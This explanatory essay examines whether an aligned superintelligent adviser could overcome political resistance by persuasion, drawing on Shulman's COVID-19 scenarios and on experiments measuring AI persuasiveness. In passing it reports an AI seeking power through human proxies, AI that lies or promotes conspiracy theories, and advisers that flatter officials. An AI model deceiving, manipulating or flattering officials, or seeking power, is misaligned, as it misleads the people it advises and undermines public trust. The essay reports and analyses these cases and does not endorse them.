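# The "just persuade them" argument: could an aligned superintelligent adviser overcome political resistance?

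## What is the "just persuade them" argument, and what does it assume?

The "just persuade them" argument holds that a superintelligent adviser would be capable enough to persuade reluctant officials, so the laws, treaties and institutions that people might build before it arrives matter less than they otherwise would. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and advice. Some people who expect it think most of the world's problems can wait until then, because it will solve them. One objection is that presidents and parliaments often ignore good advice and may well ignore a superintelligence's advice too. The "just persuade them" argument is a reply to that objection.

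The "just persuade them" argument takes one sentence to state, but it depends on about seven premises, only one of which is that the adviser is skilled with words.

### The intelligence explosion and the case for waiting

The debate starts from the forecast of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of progress happen in a few years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base this forecast on AI labour growing far faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. By their 2025 figures, the raw computation behind notable frontier training runs was rising about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of three each year, and refinements after the main training run added perhaps another factor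 of three. Multiplied together, these gains come to more than thirtyfold a year. This growth has little effect on the overall pace of research while AI does only a small share of it. Once AI can do a researcher's job, it soon does most of the world's research, and research as a whole speeds up.

The process may also speed itself up. In a March 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill described three feedback loops: AI that finds better algorithms for AI, AI that designs better chips, and robot-run factories that produce more chips and more factories. He was not certain that the first loop, in software, would happen, and said his colleague Tom Davidson put the odds at about even.

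To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic bomb test would then have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, while people still thought and negotiated at their usual speed.

A popular proposal is to work on alignment now and leave other problems until later. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims and respects the limits that its designers intended. Deferral, which several writers call "punting", means leaving a problem until aligned superintelligence can help with it. The alternative is advance preparation, meaning the laws, institutions, agreements, expertise and public understanding that people build before superintelligence arrives.

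MacAskill and Moorhouse present the case for deferral in order to contest it. A sceptic could point out that many of the problems on their list will arise only after superintelligence exists. If that superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and no space treaty or charter of rights for digital minds will make any difference. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems. The sceptic would conclude that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for.

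A blunter version appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people seeking the most effective ways to do good. Albert (2025) asked in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* why anyone who expects superintelligence still spends money on global health, pandemics or animal welfare, if AI "aligned with human values" will probably deal with them all. One commenter answered that many children will die of malaria in the meantime.

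Even critics of deferral accept that it is often sensible. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if AI will soon search for drug candidates far faster than people can, extra years of searching by hand add little. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the case for punting, or deferring work, is "true in many cases, but not in all". The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends deferral for a single problem, the worry that people will lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over economic and political work. Because the problem would develop slowly, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can use powerful AI to work on it, which the essay says "suggests punting work on this". In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht partly agrees, but for a different reason. He thinks people know so little about superintelligent systems, and about the governments that will face them, that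 detailed policy for them is likely to address the wrong problems, and he would rather work now on a healthy political environment. None of these arguments depends on the adviser being persuasive, so a person can reject the "just persuade them" argument and still put off a good deal of work.

The weak spot in the sceptic's dilemma is the phrase "use it to solve". Finding the right molecule is most of the solution when the goal is a new drug, but even if a superintelligence works out the ideal terms of a treaty, governments still have to sign it.

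### The objection from politics, and the reply

Political resistance is officials' failure to adopt a wise policy, whether from ignorance, distrust, self-interest or lack of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fair amount of it. Decision-makers may be unfamiliar with AI advice, distrust it, or expect to dislike it even when it is correct, and they may follow only the parts they like. As evidence, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that ministers could get better advice today by listening to impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expected companies to hand work over to AI quickly and governments to lag well behind, partly because of procurement rules and worries about data privacy.

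A commenter under Albert's post made the same objection about farming. The commenter wrote that AI may replace agronomists, but "AI won't change policies", and the division of farmland into small parcels is a matter of policy.

The "just persuade them" argument is that an aligned superintelligent system that counsels political leaders ("the adviser") could overcome political resistance by persuading the people who resist. If the adviser can out-think every lobbyist and speechwriter, it should be able to persuade an agriculture minister, for example.

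No canonical text sets out this reply, which is reconstructed here from claims made separately in forum posts and interviews. The claim about raw ability appears in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*. It describes a conversation in which a friend argued that people adapt to new tricks and that society pushes back, and was answered with examples of powerful historical figures and the line "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (artificial superintelligence). Greenblatt (2025) defends the claim that good advice dissolves political problems in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, writing that giving everyone a capable AI representative, aligned to them and early enough, "would resolve most of these concerns". The researcher Carl Shulman has a fuller positive account of how such advice could win politicians over. The claim about ability also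 has some experimental support, since AI systems beat expert human persuaders in four experiments summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*.

None of these writers makes the full argument, from persuasive power to the conclusion that preparation can wait. Anyone reconstructing it has to supply the steps that connect the parts, and a defender of the argument might choose different ones.

### The argument in seven premises

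1. Whoever controls the adviser permits it to persuade officials.
2. Officials consult the adviser and trust it enough to listen.
3. The adviser can change what those officials believe.
4. Officials who believe the advice come to want the wise policy.
5. Officials who want the policy can carry it out.
6. All of this happens before the chance to act has passed.
7. If all of this would happen, preparing in advance is worth less.

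Therefore people can leave political resistance, for the most part, to the adviser.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the case of an agreement that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being, so that people can first think about how to govern what is out there. Suppose the adviser judges the agreement wise but the president of a spacefaring country opposes it. The firm or agency that runs the adviser must first let it press a head of state on policy, which many voters might dislike. The president must agree to hear the advice and keep listening when it is unwelcome. The adviser must then change the president's beliefs, for example by showing that a race for other stars would end badly for everyone. A president can believe that and still prefer to win the race. A president who does come to want the agreement still needs a legislature to ratify it and rival powers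 to sign it, and somebody may launch a probe before all this is done.

The word "aligned" makes the premise about permission easy to overlook, but alignment leaves open whose aims the adviser serves. Another commenter under Albert's post asked, "Exactly who did you solve alignment for?" and listed candidates ranging from Vladimir Putin to the philosopher Peter Singer. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a spectrum of possible AI characters, from a wholly obedient tool ("A hammer doesn't push back") to an AI with goals entirely its own. He wanted something in between, with broad prosocial drives but no particular moral doctrine to promote.

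The argument depends heavily on where the adviser sits on that spectrum. An adviser at the hammer end, working for the president, would help block the space agreement as readily as it would help draft it, and wouldn't try to change the president's mind unless asked. An adviser with some concern for the public good might raise the matter unprompted. The people who wrote its character would then influence what heads of state hear, and someone would have to accept that influence.

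Six of the premises describe events. The claim that preparation is then worth less is a judgement about value, and it could be false even if every event happened, for example if officials trusted the adviser only because of years of earlier preparation.

### How "persuade" and "reluctant" change their meaning

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or decides through communication. The argument needs a changed belief, a changed decision and a changed outcome, which are three separate achievements, but the word "persuade" makes them sound like one. Our imaginary president may leave the conversation with new beliefs about interstellar races, and the agreement may still fail in committee.

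"Persuade" can also cover different methods, from rational persuasion, which gives listeners true information and sound reasons they can assess, to manipulation, which deceives them or bypasses their judgement. The premise about ability looks most secure if the word covers both, plus whatever else has worked in the past. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, for example, draws on historical figures to discuss an AI that wants power and helps human proxies take over a nation. People who take over nations also use threats, favours and, in some cases, armies. What an AI could achieve by such means is little evidence of what an honest adviser could achieve with a president who doesn't want to listen.

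The premise about permission is more plausible when "persuade" is read narrowly. It is fairly easy to imagine a public that tolerates an AI giving ministers accurate briefings, and much harder to imagine one that tolerates an AI influencing ministers by any means available. The argument can therefore rely on the broad sense to show that the adviser is able to persuade and on the narrow sense to show that it would be allowed to, but no single adviser has both the ability and the permission, so a defender has to choose one sense. If the adviser is honest, the relevant claim is about how much honesty can sway politicians, which is a smaller claim than the one about history's great persuaders.

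Political leaders might also follow an adviser's recommendations without being persuaded by its arguments. A commenter on the forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* objected that the essay was hardly about persuasion and instead described a "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence". For example, a minister might sign whatever the adviser recommends on space law because its last fifty recommendations were right, without understanding the law itself. Deference may well be a more promising route than persuasion, since it doesn't require brilliant rhetoric and could work on subjects the minister can't follow. But it requires a track record, which takes time to build. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people would hand more and more decisions to AI advisers, and he expected their trust to grow "over the course of years".

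"Reluctant" is just as ambiguous. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, lists reasons leaders might miss an available peaceful settlement. They may misunderstand their position and hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair. The only workable settlement may be too convoluted and new for them to trust in time. A leader who is using AI to solidify power may choose a war that is bad for the country but good for the leader. Or a nation may value its sovereignty more than the deal.

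Only the misunderstanding is an error that information would correct. Four presidents might fail to sign the space agreement for four different reasons. The first has never understood what is at stake, and an afternoon with the adviser might be enough to change that. The second suspects that the adviser works for a rival launch company, and will discount what it says. The third understands the stakes but has donors who plan to sell interstellar travel, so the adviser must find a better offer or appeal to motives stronger than loyalty to the donors. The fourth is keen to sign but cannot get the treaty through the legislature, which is a veto player (a person or body whose consent a policy change requires), so the adviser has to persuade the legislature instead.

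An argument based only on the ignorant president doesn't support a conclusion about political resistance in general, because that conclusion also has to hold for the other three presidents.

### The weak version and the strong version

In the weak version of the argument, persuasion by a superintelligent adviser would lead officials to adopt wise policies more often than they otherwise would. In the strong version, political resistance would no longer matter, so nobody has reason to prepare for it.

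Few people who take superintelligence seriously would deny the weak version. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue against leaving everything to superintelligence, think AI advisers "might help significantly" with high-stakes decisions, but they object that the help can come too late for some problems and that leaders may not use it. Only the strong version would justify doing nothing, because even an extraordinary adviser that halved the number of wise policies lost to politics would leave the other half lost.

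A 2025 dispute divided along nearly the same line, over whether giving every citizen an AI representative would solve the problem of gradual disempowerment. Greenblatt thought the problem "would be mostly resolved" if people had aligned representatives to help them wield the power they have now. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, granted that such representatives help "at the margin" but denied that they solve the problem. His first reason was that states and corporations pursue goals too, not only individuals. A commenter under Greenblatt's post made that worry more specific by imagining a citizen whose representative is about as able as GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, facing a government that runs tens of thousands of copies of a much stronger model. The commenter expected the citizen's representative to end up believing whatever the government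 wanted. Persuasion is a general-purpose ability, and systems other than the wise adviser may have it too.

Greenblatt is optimistic about AI advice and comes closer to the strong version than the others, but he still recommended preparing in advance. He wanted pressure on AI companies to align models to individual users, rules that would let outside firms customise those models, and more public awareness of what AI can do. He doubted that good advisers would arrive before much of the damage was done, but thought people could plausibly speed up their arrival. He would leave it to the advisers to research how whole societies might stay on course.

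### Multiplying the steps

The premises about permission, trust, belief, desire, power and time form a chain, and persuasion delivers the policy only if every link holds. Call them A1 to A6. The probability that all six hold is

P(all six) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × P(A3 | A1, A2) × … × P(A6 | A1, …, A5)

The upright bar means "given that". P(A2 | A1) is the probability that officials consult and trust the adviser, given that its controllers let it try. If every factor is the same, the product falls quickly:

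| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 |

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how demanding the strong version is. Someone who is 95% sure of each step should expect the chain to fail about one time in four, and 95% confidence in the whole chain requires a little over 99% confidence in each step. The weak version holds in all three rows, because even a 26% chance of winning over a president who would otherwise have refused is well worth having.

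Chains like this have a poor reputation, which they partly deserve. Anyone can make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest-looking probability. Some forecasters call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

One mistake is to overlook that the steps are correlated. Suppose that in half of countries officials already rely on AI advice and each step has a 0.99 chance of success, while in the other half officials deeply mistrust it and each step has a 0.61 chance. Across all countries, any single step then has a 0.8 chance, and 0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26. But the right answer is 0.50, because the receptive countries nearly always complete all six steps. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Those conditional probabilities climb from 0.80 at the first step to 0.96 at the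 last, because each success is evidence that the country is a receptive one. Avoiding the mistake is hard in practice, because it means seriously imagining a president who has already consulted the adviser, trusted it and changed course, and only then asking how likely the next step is.

Dependence between the assumptions can also make them less likely to hold together. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that once AI can argue for anything better than people can, people may become more stubborn and more wary of arguments in general. If so, the adviser's persuasive ability would also make officials less willing to listen to it. Someone who rates trust highly because they picture a helpful assistant, and persuasive power highly because they picture an irresistible one, is multiplying estimates from two different scenarios.

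The chain also describes only one route. If the president refuses, the adviser might persuade the legislature, the voters, or the next president. If two independent routes each have a 0.26 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.46. The true gain is smaller because real routes aren't independent. A ban on political persuasion by AI, or a probe already on its way, would close them all. Some wise policies will also pass because officials already wanted them.

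The strong version, however, is a claim about political resistance in general, so success with one agreement does not establish it. MacAskill and Moorhouse sort the challenges of an intelligence explosion under ten headings. If each heading included just one decision that depended on persuasion, and the adviser had an independent 95% chance of succeeding at each, it would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at all ten.

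## How could an honest adviser win over a reluctant leader?

The fullest case for the "just persuade them" argument comes from Carl Shulman, who is known for detailed scenarios about superhuman AI. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman described how trustworthy AI advisers could change what governments do, using the COVID-19 pandemic as his main example. In his account, the adviser influences leaders mostly because people know it tends to be right, and rhetoric plays little part.

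### Five mechanisms

Many political disputes are partly about facts, and the evidence often leaves each side room to believe what suits it. Shulman gave the example of a claim that a reasonable person would consider 70% likely. People who find it convenient treat it as certain, and their opponents treat it as certainly false. If both sides accepted the adviser as accurate and unbiased, a minister could plan around the 70%. Shulman imagined computer scientists on the left and the right separately training AI systems to predict events, and finding that the systems' answers matched. He thought such agreement impresses even people who can't follow the reasoning, as when scientists of every religion agree on when the dinosaurs lived. Whether officials could verify an adviser is a separate problem.

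A leader may also adopt a good policy for selfish reasons. The adviser can forecast how each option would affect the leader's chances of re-election or, in a one-party state, the party's hold on power. This can change the leader's beliefs about how to reach their goals without changing the goals themselves. It works when the good policy also helps the leader stay in power, which it sometimes doesn't.

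Officials often avoid sensible risks because they would take the blame for a failure, while few people would notice the harm done by caution. If everyone knows that a reliable adviser recommended the risk, an official who took it and failed can point to the advice.

Public advice also makes refusal riskier for a leader. Shulman imagined a system called "HonestGPT" that anyone could consult. A leader who went against its well-known advice and then presided over a disaster would look much worse to voters than one who had made an ordinary mistake. He compared this to the rule against inventing sources in journalism. Even many partisan outlets follow that rule because outsiders can easily catch them breaking it, while it is much harder to prove that an outlet misled readers by selecting certain true stories. Cheap, trusted AI checks could make it just as easy to show that a politician had ignored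 the best available estimate.

The last mechanism is abundant skilled labour. A leader who wants a policy may not have enough competent and trusted people to carry it out. Shulman's example was Donald Trump in 2020, who wanted a vaccine quickly but could not master all the technology or put a trusted expert everywhere the work might stall. Many copies of a capable AI could serve as those experts.

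Most of these mechanisms don't require extraordinary eloquence, so Shulman's version of the argument would still hold if AI could never be much more persuasive than a good human speaker. The argument doesn't depend on manipulation either.

However, these mechanisms do not all fit the same adviser. A president would want advice on winning the next election to stay private, but advice can only shield a leader from blame or prompt voters to pressure the leader if the public can see it. A government could have a private adviser and a public one, but a leader who controlled both could decide which advice to release.

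### The COVID-19 pandemic, stage by stage

**Prevention spending.** Shulman started with the period before the COVID-19 outbreak. He put the pandemic's damage at more than $10 trillion, and pointed out that specialists already knew that pandemics recur and that coronaviruses were a likely source. He thought it would be worth spending $100 billion in one year to block a pandemic in the next. If a $10 trillion pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any given year, it costs $100 billion a year on average, so spending on that scale is reasonable. Here the adviser would have to persuade legislators and finance ministers, and it would do so with a credible forecast.

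But governments already had plenty of advice. Eleven high-level panels and commissions had made specific recommendations in 16 reports since 2011, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). The reports were consistent with one another, but governments implemented few of their recommendations. A defender of Shulman could answer that reports are a poor substitute for an adviser with a long record of accurate forecasts, which any voter could ask whether the budget was too small. That may well be right, but it relies on voters to put pressure on leaders over an issue where success means that no pandemic happens.

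A better adviser might also have changed what governments spent the money on. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that countries' preparedness scores were unrelated to how well they contained the virus. The United States had the highest overall score on one index. The scores did not account for political leadership, speed of response or trust in government. A superintelligent adviser might have noticed the omission, but recommending a bigger budget would hardly have built that trust.

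Shulman suggested that local officials in Wuhan may have slowed early reporting of the outbreak to their superiors, because a panic could have hurt their careers. He imagined advisers at two levels. One would read hospital data and newspaper reports for the national leadership, and forecast how an uncontrolled outbreak would harm the country and the party. That forecast would appeal to the leaders' interest in their own survival. The other would tell local officials that reporting the outbreak was the right course given the country's objectives, which would give them a defence if their superiors complained.

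Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia on 30 December 2019. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January, and the city locked down on 23 January, only 24 days after the notices. An adviser that brought the warning forward by even a week might have made a large difference.

It is less clear whom an adviser would have needed to persuade in Wuhan. According to Global Voices' *Public outcry over Wuhan coronavirus leads to blame game in China* (2020), the central government called local officials inefficient, while the local government replied that centralised control of information had stopped it from sharing news in real time. If the local government was right, persuading a city official would have achieved little, because the city did not set the rule. *Dali Yang How Covid Wasn't Contained*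 (Peaple, 2024) describes research by the political scientist Dali Yang, who found that failed reporting, groupthink among experts and weaknesses in the political system all contributed to the failure to contain Covid. An independent forecaster could plausibly help with groupthink, but the political system is a much harder problem.

Whether an adviser can protect an official from blame also depends on who assigns the blame. Ran and Yan (2021), in *When Transparency Meets Accountability*, describe earlier studies that trace Chinese officials' blame avoidance to how their superiors evaluate them. Saying "The adviser told me to report it" protects a Wuhan official only if those superiors accept it as a defence. The superiors would have to adopt that policy, and officials would have to trust it, before the first patients arrived.

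According to Shulman, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) botched its own test and stopped everyone else from testing. His remedy was an adviser that would persuade the president to overrule the agency by showing him how the delay in testing threatened his re-election.

The actual obstacle was that other laboratories needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for their own tests, and the CDC's test was the only one that had it until 29 February 2020. The details are in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. Public health laboratories began reporting faults in the CDC's test by 10 February, but the FDA went on assuming that dozens of them were using it. On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that only seven were, but that the country's needs were being met.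 Many laboratories did not know that they could apply for authorisation of their own tests.

The people who most needed to change their minds were therefore FDA officials, who lacked facts but were hardly reluctant. Eight days after learning the number, the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before they applied for authorisation. An adviser with access to the laboratories' reports could probably have saved a week or more without having to frighten the president about the election. This is the strongest of Shulman's five cases, partly because it involves so little political resistance.

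Even so, information would not have removed every delay. Contamination during manufacturing had spoiled the CDC's kits, and an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in the agency's quality processes that may have contributed to the failure. Of the 226 companies that tried to get material for checking their own tests, 173 told the watchdog that it was at least somewhat challenging. The FDA's looser rules also let some poor tests onto the market, so its earlier caution was not simply a mistake for an adviser to correct.

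Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid to mass-produce vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Shulman thought it should have spent at least ten times as much. He said European governments haggled over prices and lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they "saved". In his view, officials held back because paying for a useless vaccine would have embarrassed them, while nobody would have blamed them for deaths that a larger programme might have prevented. HonestGPT would have had to win over the ministers and budget officials who approved the money. If it had publicly recommended the larger programme, they could have cited its advice if the vaccines failed, and voters could have punished those who refused.

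This diagnosis is plausible, but it is Shulman's interpretation, and fear of blame may not have been the main constraint. A minister who fully trusted the forecast might still have refused because the money would come out of another department's budget.

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a virus to test quickly whether a vaccine protects them. Shulman noted that Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election. Shulman thought an adviser asked to maximise his chances would have recommended challenge trials and predicted what would slow them down, such as arguments over which version of the virus to use and committees that went home for the weekend instead of deciding three days sooner. At this stage, self-interest gives the leader a reason to act, and the adviser can use abundant labour to find the obstacles and help clear them.

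The president is easy to persuade, since he already wanted speed. The regulators and committees still stand in the way, and Shulman's adviser deals with some of them by telling the president which person to replace and which regulation to cancel, rather than by persuading them. This may have been justified here, because Shulman thought that getting vaccines out fast was both the better policy and the better campaign strategy. But if the harmful policy had been the popular one that year, the same adviser, asked the same question, would have named different people to replace.

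### Wiblin's objections and Shulman's replies

Wiblin then raised the objections of an imagined sceptic, who would call all this typical of scientists who think society is as easy to fix as physics.

One objection was that some things cannot be known without experiments that nobody will be able to run, however clever the adviser is. Shulman replied that some people already forecast political and economic events better than others, so forecasting is a skill that can be improved. He said people also understand disease and economics far better than they did 200 years ago, and AI will bring vastly more effort to such questions. He added that people who best understood the new vaccine technology were more likely to expect fast vaccines, while others relied too heavily on the slow trials of the past.

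This reply shows that there is room for improvement, but not how much. Later in the interview, Shulman himself described a limit. An AI can learn Go from millions of separate games, but the world has only one economic history, and its parts are all connected. He expected a superintelligent economist to forecast much better than today's forecasters, but much worse than one that could study billions of planets. Predicting how a new vaccine policy will affect one presidential election looks more like economics than like Go. The adviser could often predict better than anyone else and still be unsure, and a president who dislikes a policy can put a lot of weight on a 30% chance that the adviser is wrong.

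Wiblin also doubted that people would trust even an adviser with an excellent record, given how many strange things they have believed throughout history. Shulman answered that the adviser doesn't have to convince everyone. Leaders who already hold power could have AI systems that their own allies had built or checked, and could change their behaviour based on the systems' advice. Politicians' habit of choosing advisers for loyalty, which normally makes it harder for them to get good advice, would then make it easier.

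Giving a leader an adviser they trust is a good answer for decisions that the leader can make alone. It does less for decisions that need a legislature, unless the legislators also have advisers they trust. It also keeps only some of the ways an adviser could overcome resistance. A president can learn from a private system how to win an election or speed up a trial, but a system that only the president's party trusts gives little cover from blame and puts little pressure on anyone. Loyal advisers may also flatter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI whose objective depends partly on how well off its listener feels. They find that it tilts its advice towards what the listener would like to believe, and that even listeners who recognise this learn less from the advice.

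Shulman was cautiously hopeful about trust among the wider public. When Wiblin asked whether cheap and reliable answers would force people to face truths they would rather avoid, Shulman called this "too binary". He compared the likely effect to that of science, which changed what most people believe about the history of life without converting every creationist. The comparison supports the weak version of the "just persuade them" argument, that advice improves policy on average, much more than the strong version, that resistance stops mattering.

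The most serious objection was that politics is a contest for power. Wiblin pointed out that Democrats were sceptical of a very fast vaccine while campaigning against Trump. They might well have asked their own advisers how to slow it down.

Shulman replied that most of the public, and most activists and officials, would be appalled by a party that deliberately made a pandemic worse. Such a party can benefit only if voters blame the wrong people. He mentioned accusations that Republicans in Congress had created gridlock under President Obama and then campaigned against it. An honest adviser would make that tactic riskier, because voters could ask it who was responsible, or which party would leave them better off in four years. It could also help them distinguish the damage done by a hurricane from the damage done by a poor government response. Shulman thought the political effect could be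 enormous if even 5% of voters switched parties because of such advice.

The 5% is a supposition, but the arithmetic is sound in a close race. If the other 95% of voters split evenly, the 5% can give either party a five-point win. If the others split 55 to 45, the larger party still gets about 52% of the vote even if all of the 5% vote against it. So the reply works best in competitive elections and is weak in safe seats or in countries without real elections, such as the one where the pandemic began. It also assumes that the 5% will vote on this issue, when they may care more about taxes.

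Shulman's reply deals with sabotage better than with open conflict. Honest advice can expose a party that wrecks a policy everyone wants, but two parties that want different things may both follow excellent advice and fight each other harder. Leaders who believed the advice could still have reason to reject it, depending on what they stand to gain or lose.

### What Shulman would still prepare

Shulman's best guess was that AI would greatly improve public understanding, but he also worried that governments and other groups would use it to entrench their views. He said that people may still have to prepare by doing a lot of work on ways to test and trust honest AI advice, so that its influence grows faster than that of AI propaganda.

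He expected much of the adviser's raw ability to arrive without special effort, because companies already want systems that check their sources and make fewer mistakes. He thought independent scrutiny would need deliberate effort. He wanted watchdogs outside the AI companies to test models for honesty and bias, and thought that people trusted by rival factions should help build or audit the systems. He also urged governments to fund research into hidden instructions that could turn an AI against the people relying on it. Most of this would have to be in place before a president could safely take the adviser's word on anything important.

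When Wiblin asked how to stop a government from using powerful AI to keep itself in office, Shulman suggested new binding laws, faster supervision by the courts, and perhaps more frequent elections once technological change speeds up. He said such reforms would take a lot of foresight and meet great resistance, which was one reason he thought it worth putting some effort into them in advance. Wiblin pointed out that changing the election schedule in the United States would require a constitutional amendment.

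## How persuasive is AI, and would it work on officials?

The premise that the adviser can change officials' beliefs has more experimental support than the argument's other premises. In studies published in 2025 and 2026, AI systems discussed politics with tens of thousands of people and shifted their opinions further than expert human persuaders could, mainly by supplying many claims very quickly. But using these results to support the premise requires extrapolating from AI far short of superintelligence to the adviser, and from survey volunteers from the general public to officials.

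### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of skilled human. Their four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and the researchers did not tell listeners which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Effects are in percentage points and measure the average shift on the 0 to 100 scale compared with the control group.

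The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies that everyone would argue about and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters had good reasons to try hard, because they competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, as well as 132 random members of the public and 87 of the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

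AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups.

| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, where AI did slightly better than its overall average. The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points less than AI's.

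Whether a shift of 13 points changes a listener's side depends on where the listener starts. A listener who starts at 45 ends at 58 and has changed sides, while one who starts at 20 ends at 33 and is still opposed. Among listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. These listeners most resemble a reluctant official, and AI failed to win over slightly more than half of them.

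### Why the AI was more persuasive

The researchers first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their average effect rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

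The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. So the AI was no better than a coached champion at persuading with short messages, and it had won because it could say far more in the same conversation.

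The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and people. This is strong evidence that volume matters, but the slowed AI also wrote shorter messages and made listeners wait, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

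Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Listeners might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Which explanation is right matters for an honest adviser, because a minister swayed only by the list's length has not assessed any of the reasons on it, and so has not been rationally persuaded.

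An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), pointed to the same mechanism. It tested 19 AI models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that political scientists regard well did worse still. One recasts an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other, "deep canvassing", relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Tailoring arguments to the individual listener added less than half a point.

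Telling AI models to concentrate on information made their claims less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others. Listeners rarely noticed false claims. In the comparison with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

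The 2025 study directly tested whether lying made the AI more persuasive. The researchers told one model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest adviser may therefore lose little persuasiveness by refusing to lie, as long as it can find enough true and relevant things to say, which a superintelligence presumably could.

Dishonesty doesn't seem to make an AI adviser much less persuasive either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

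Volume may also matter less when the disagreement is about a fact. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied 2,193 American adults, most of whom talked with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. The study removed possible causes of the AI's success one at a time. The AI stayed about as effective when it wrote replies half as long, when it sent a single tailored message instead of having a conversation, and when its instructions were to inform people rather than persuade them. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was forbidden to use evidence and argument.

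These results are compatible with the ones about policy. Halving the AI's replies is a much smaller cut than reducing them from 294 words to 55. Conspiracy beliefs also often rest on a few specific pieces of evidence that a good answer can address, whereas a question about housing or taxation has many considerations on each side. If the same holds for officials, an adviser could correct a minister's factual mistake in a page, but would need a long conversation to change the minister's mind about a contested policy.

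### From opinions to actions, and how long the effects last

Rating a view on a scale is very different from making a decision. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk with either AI or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

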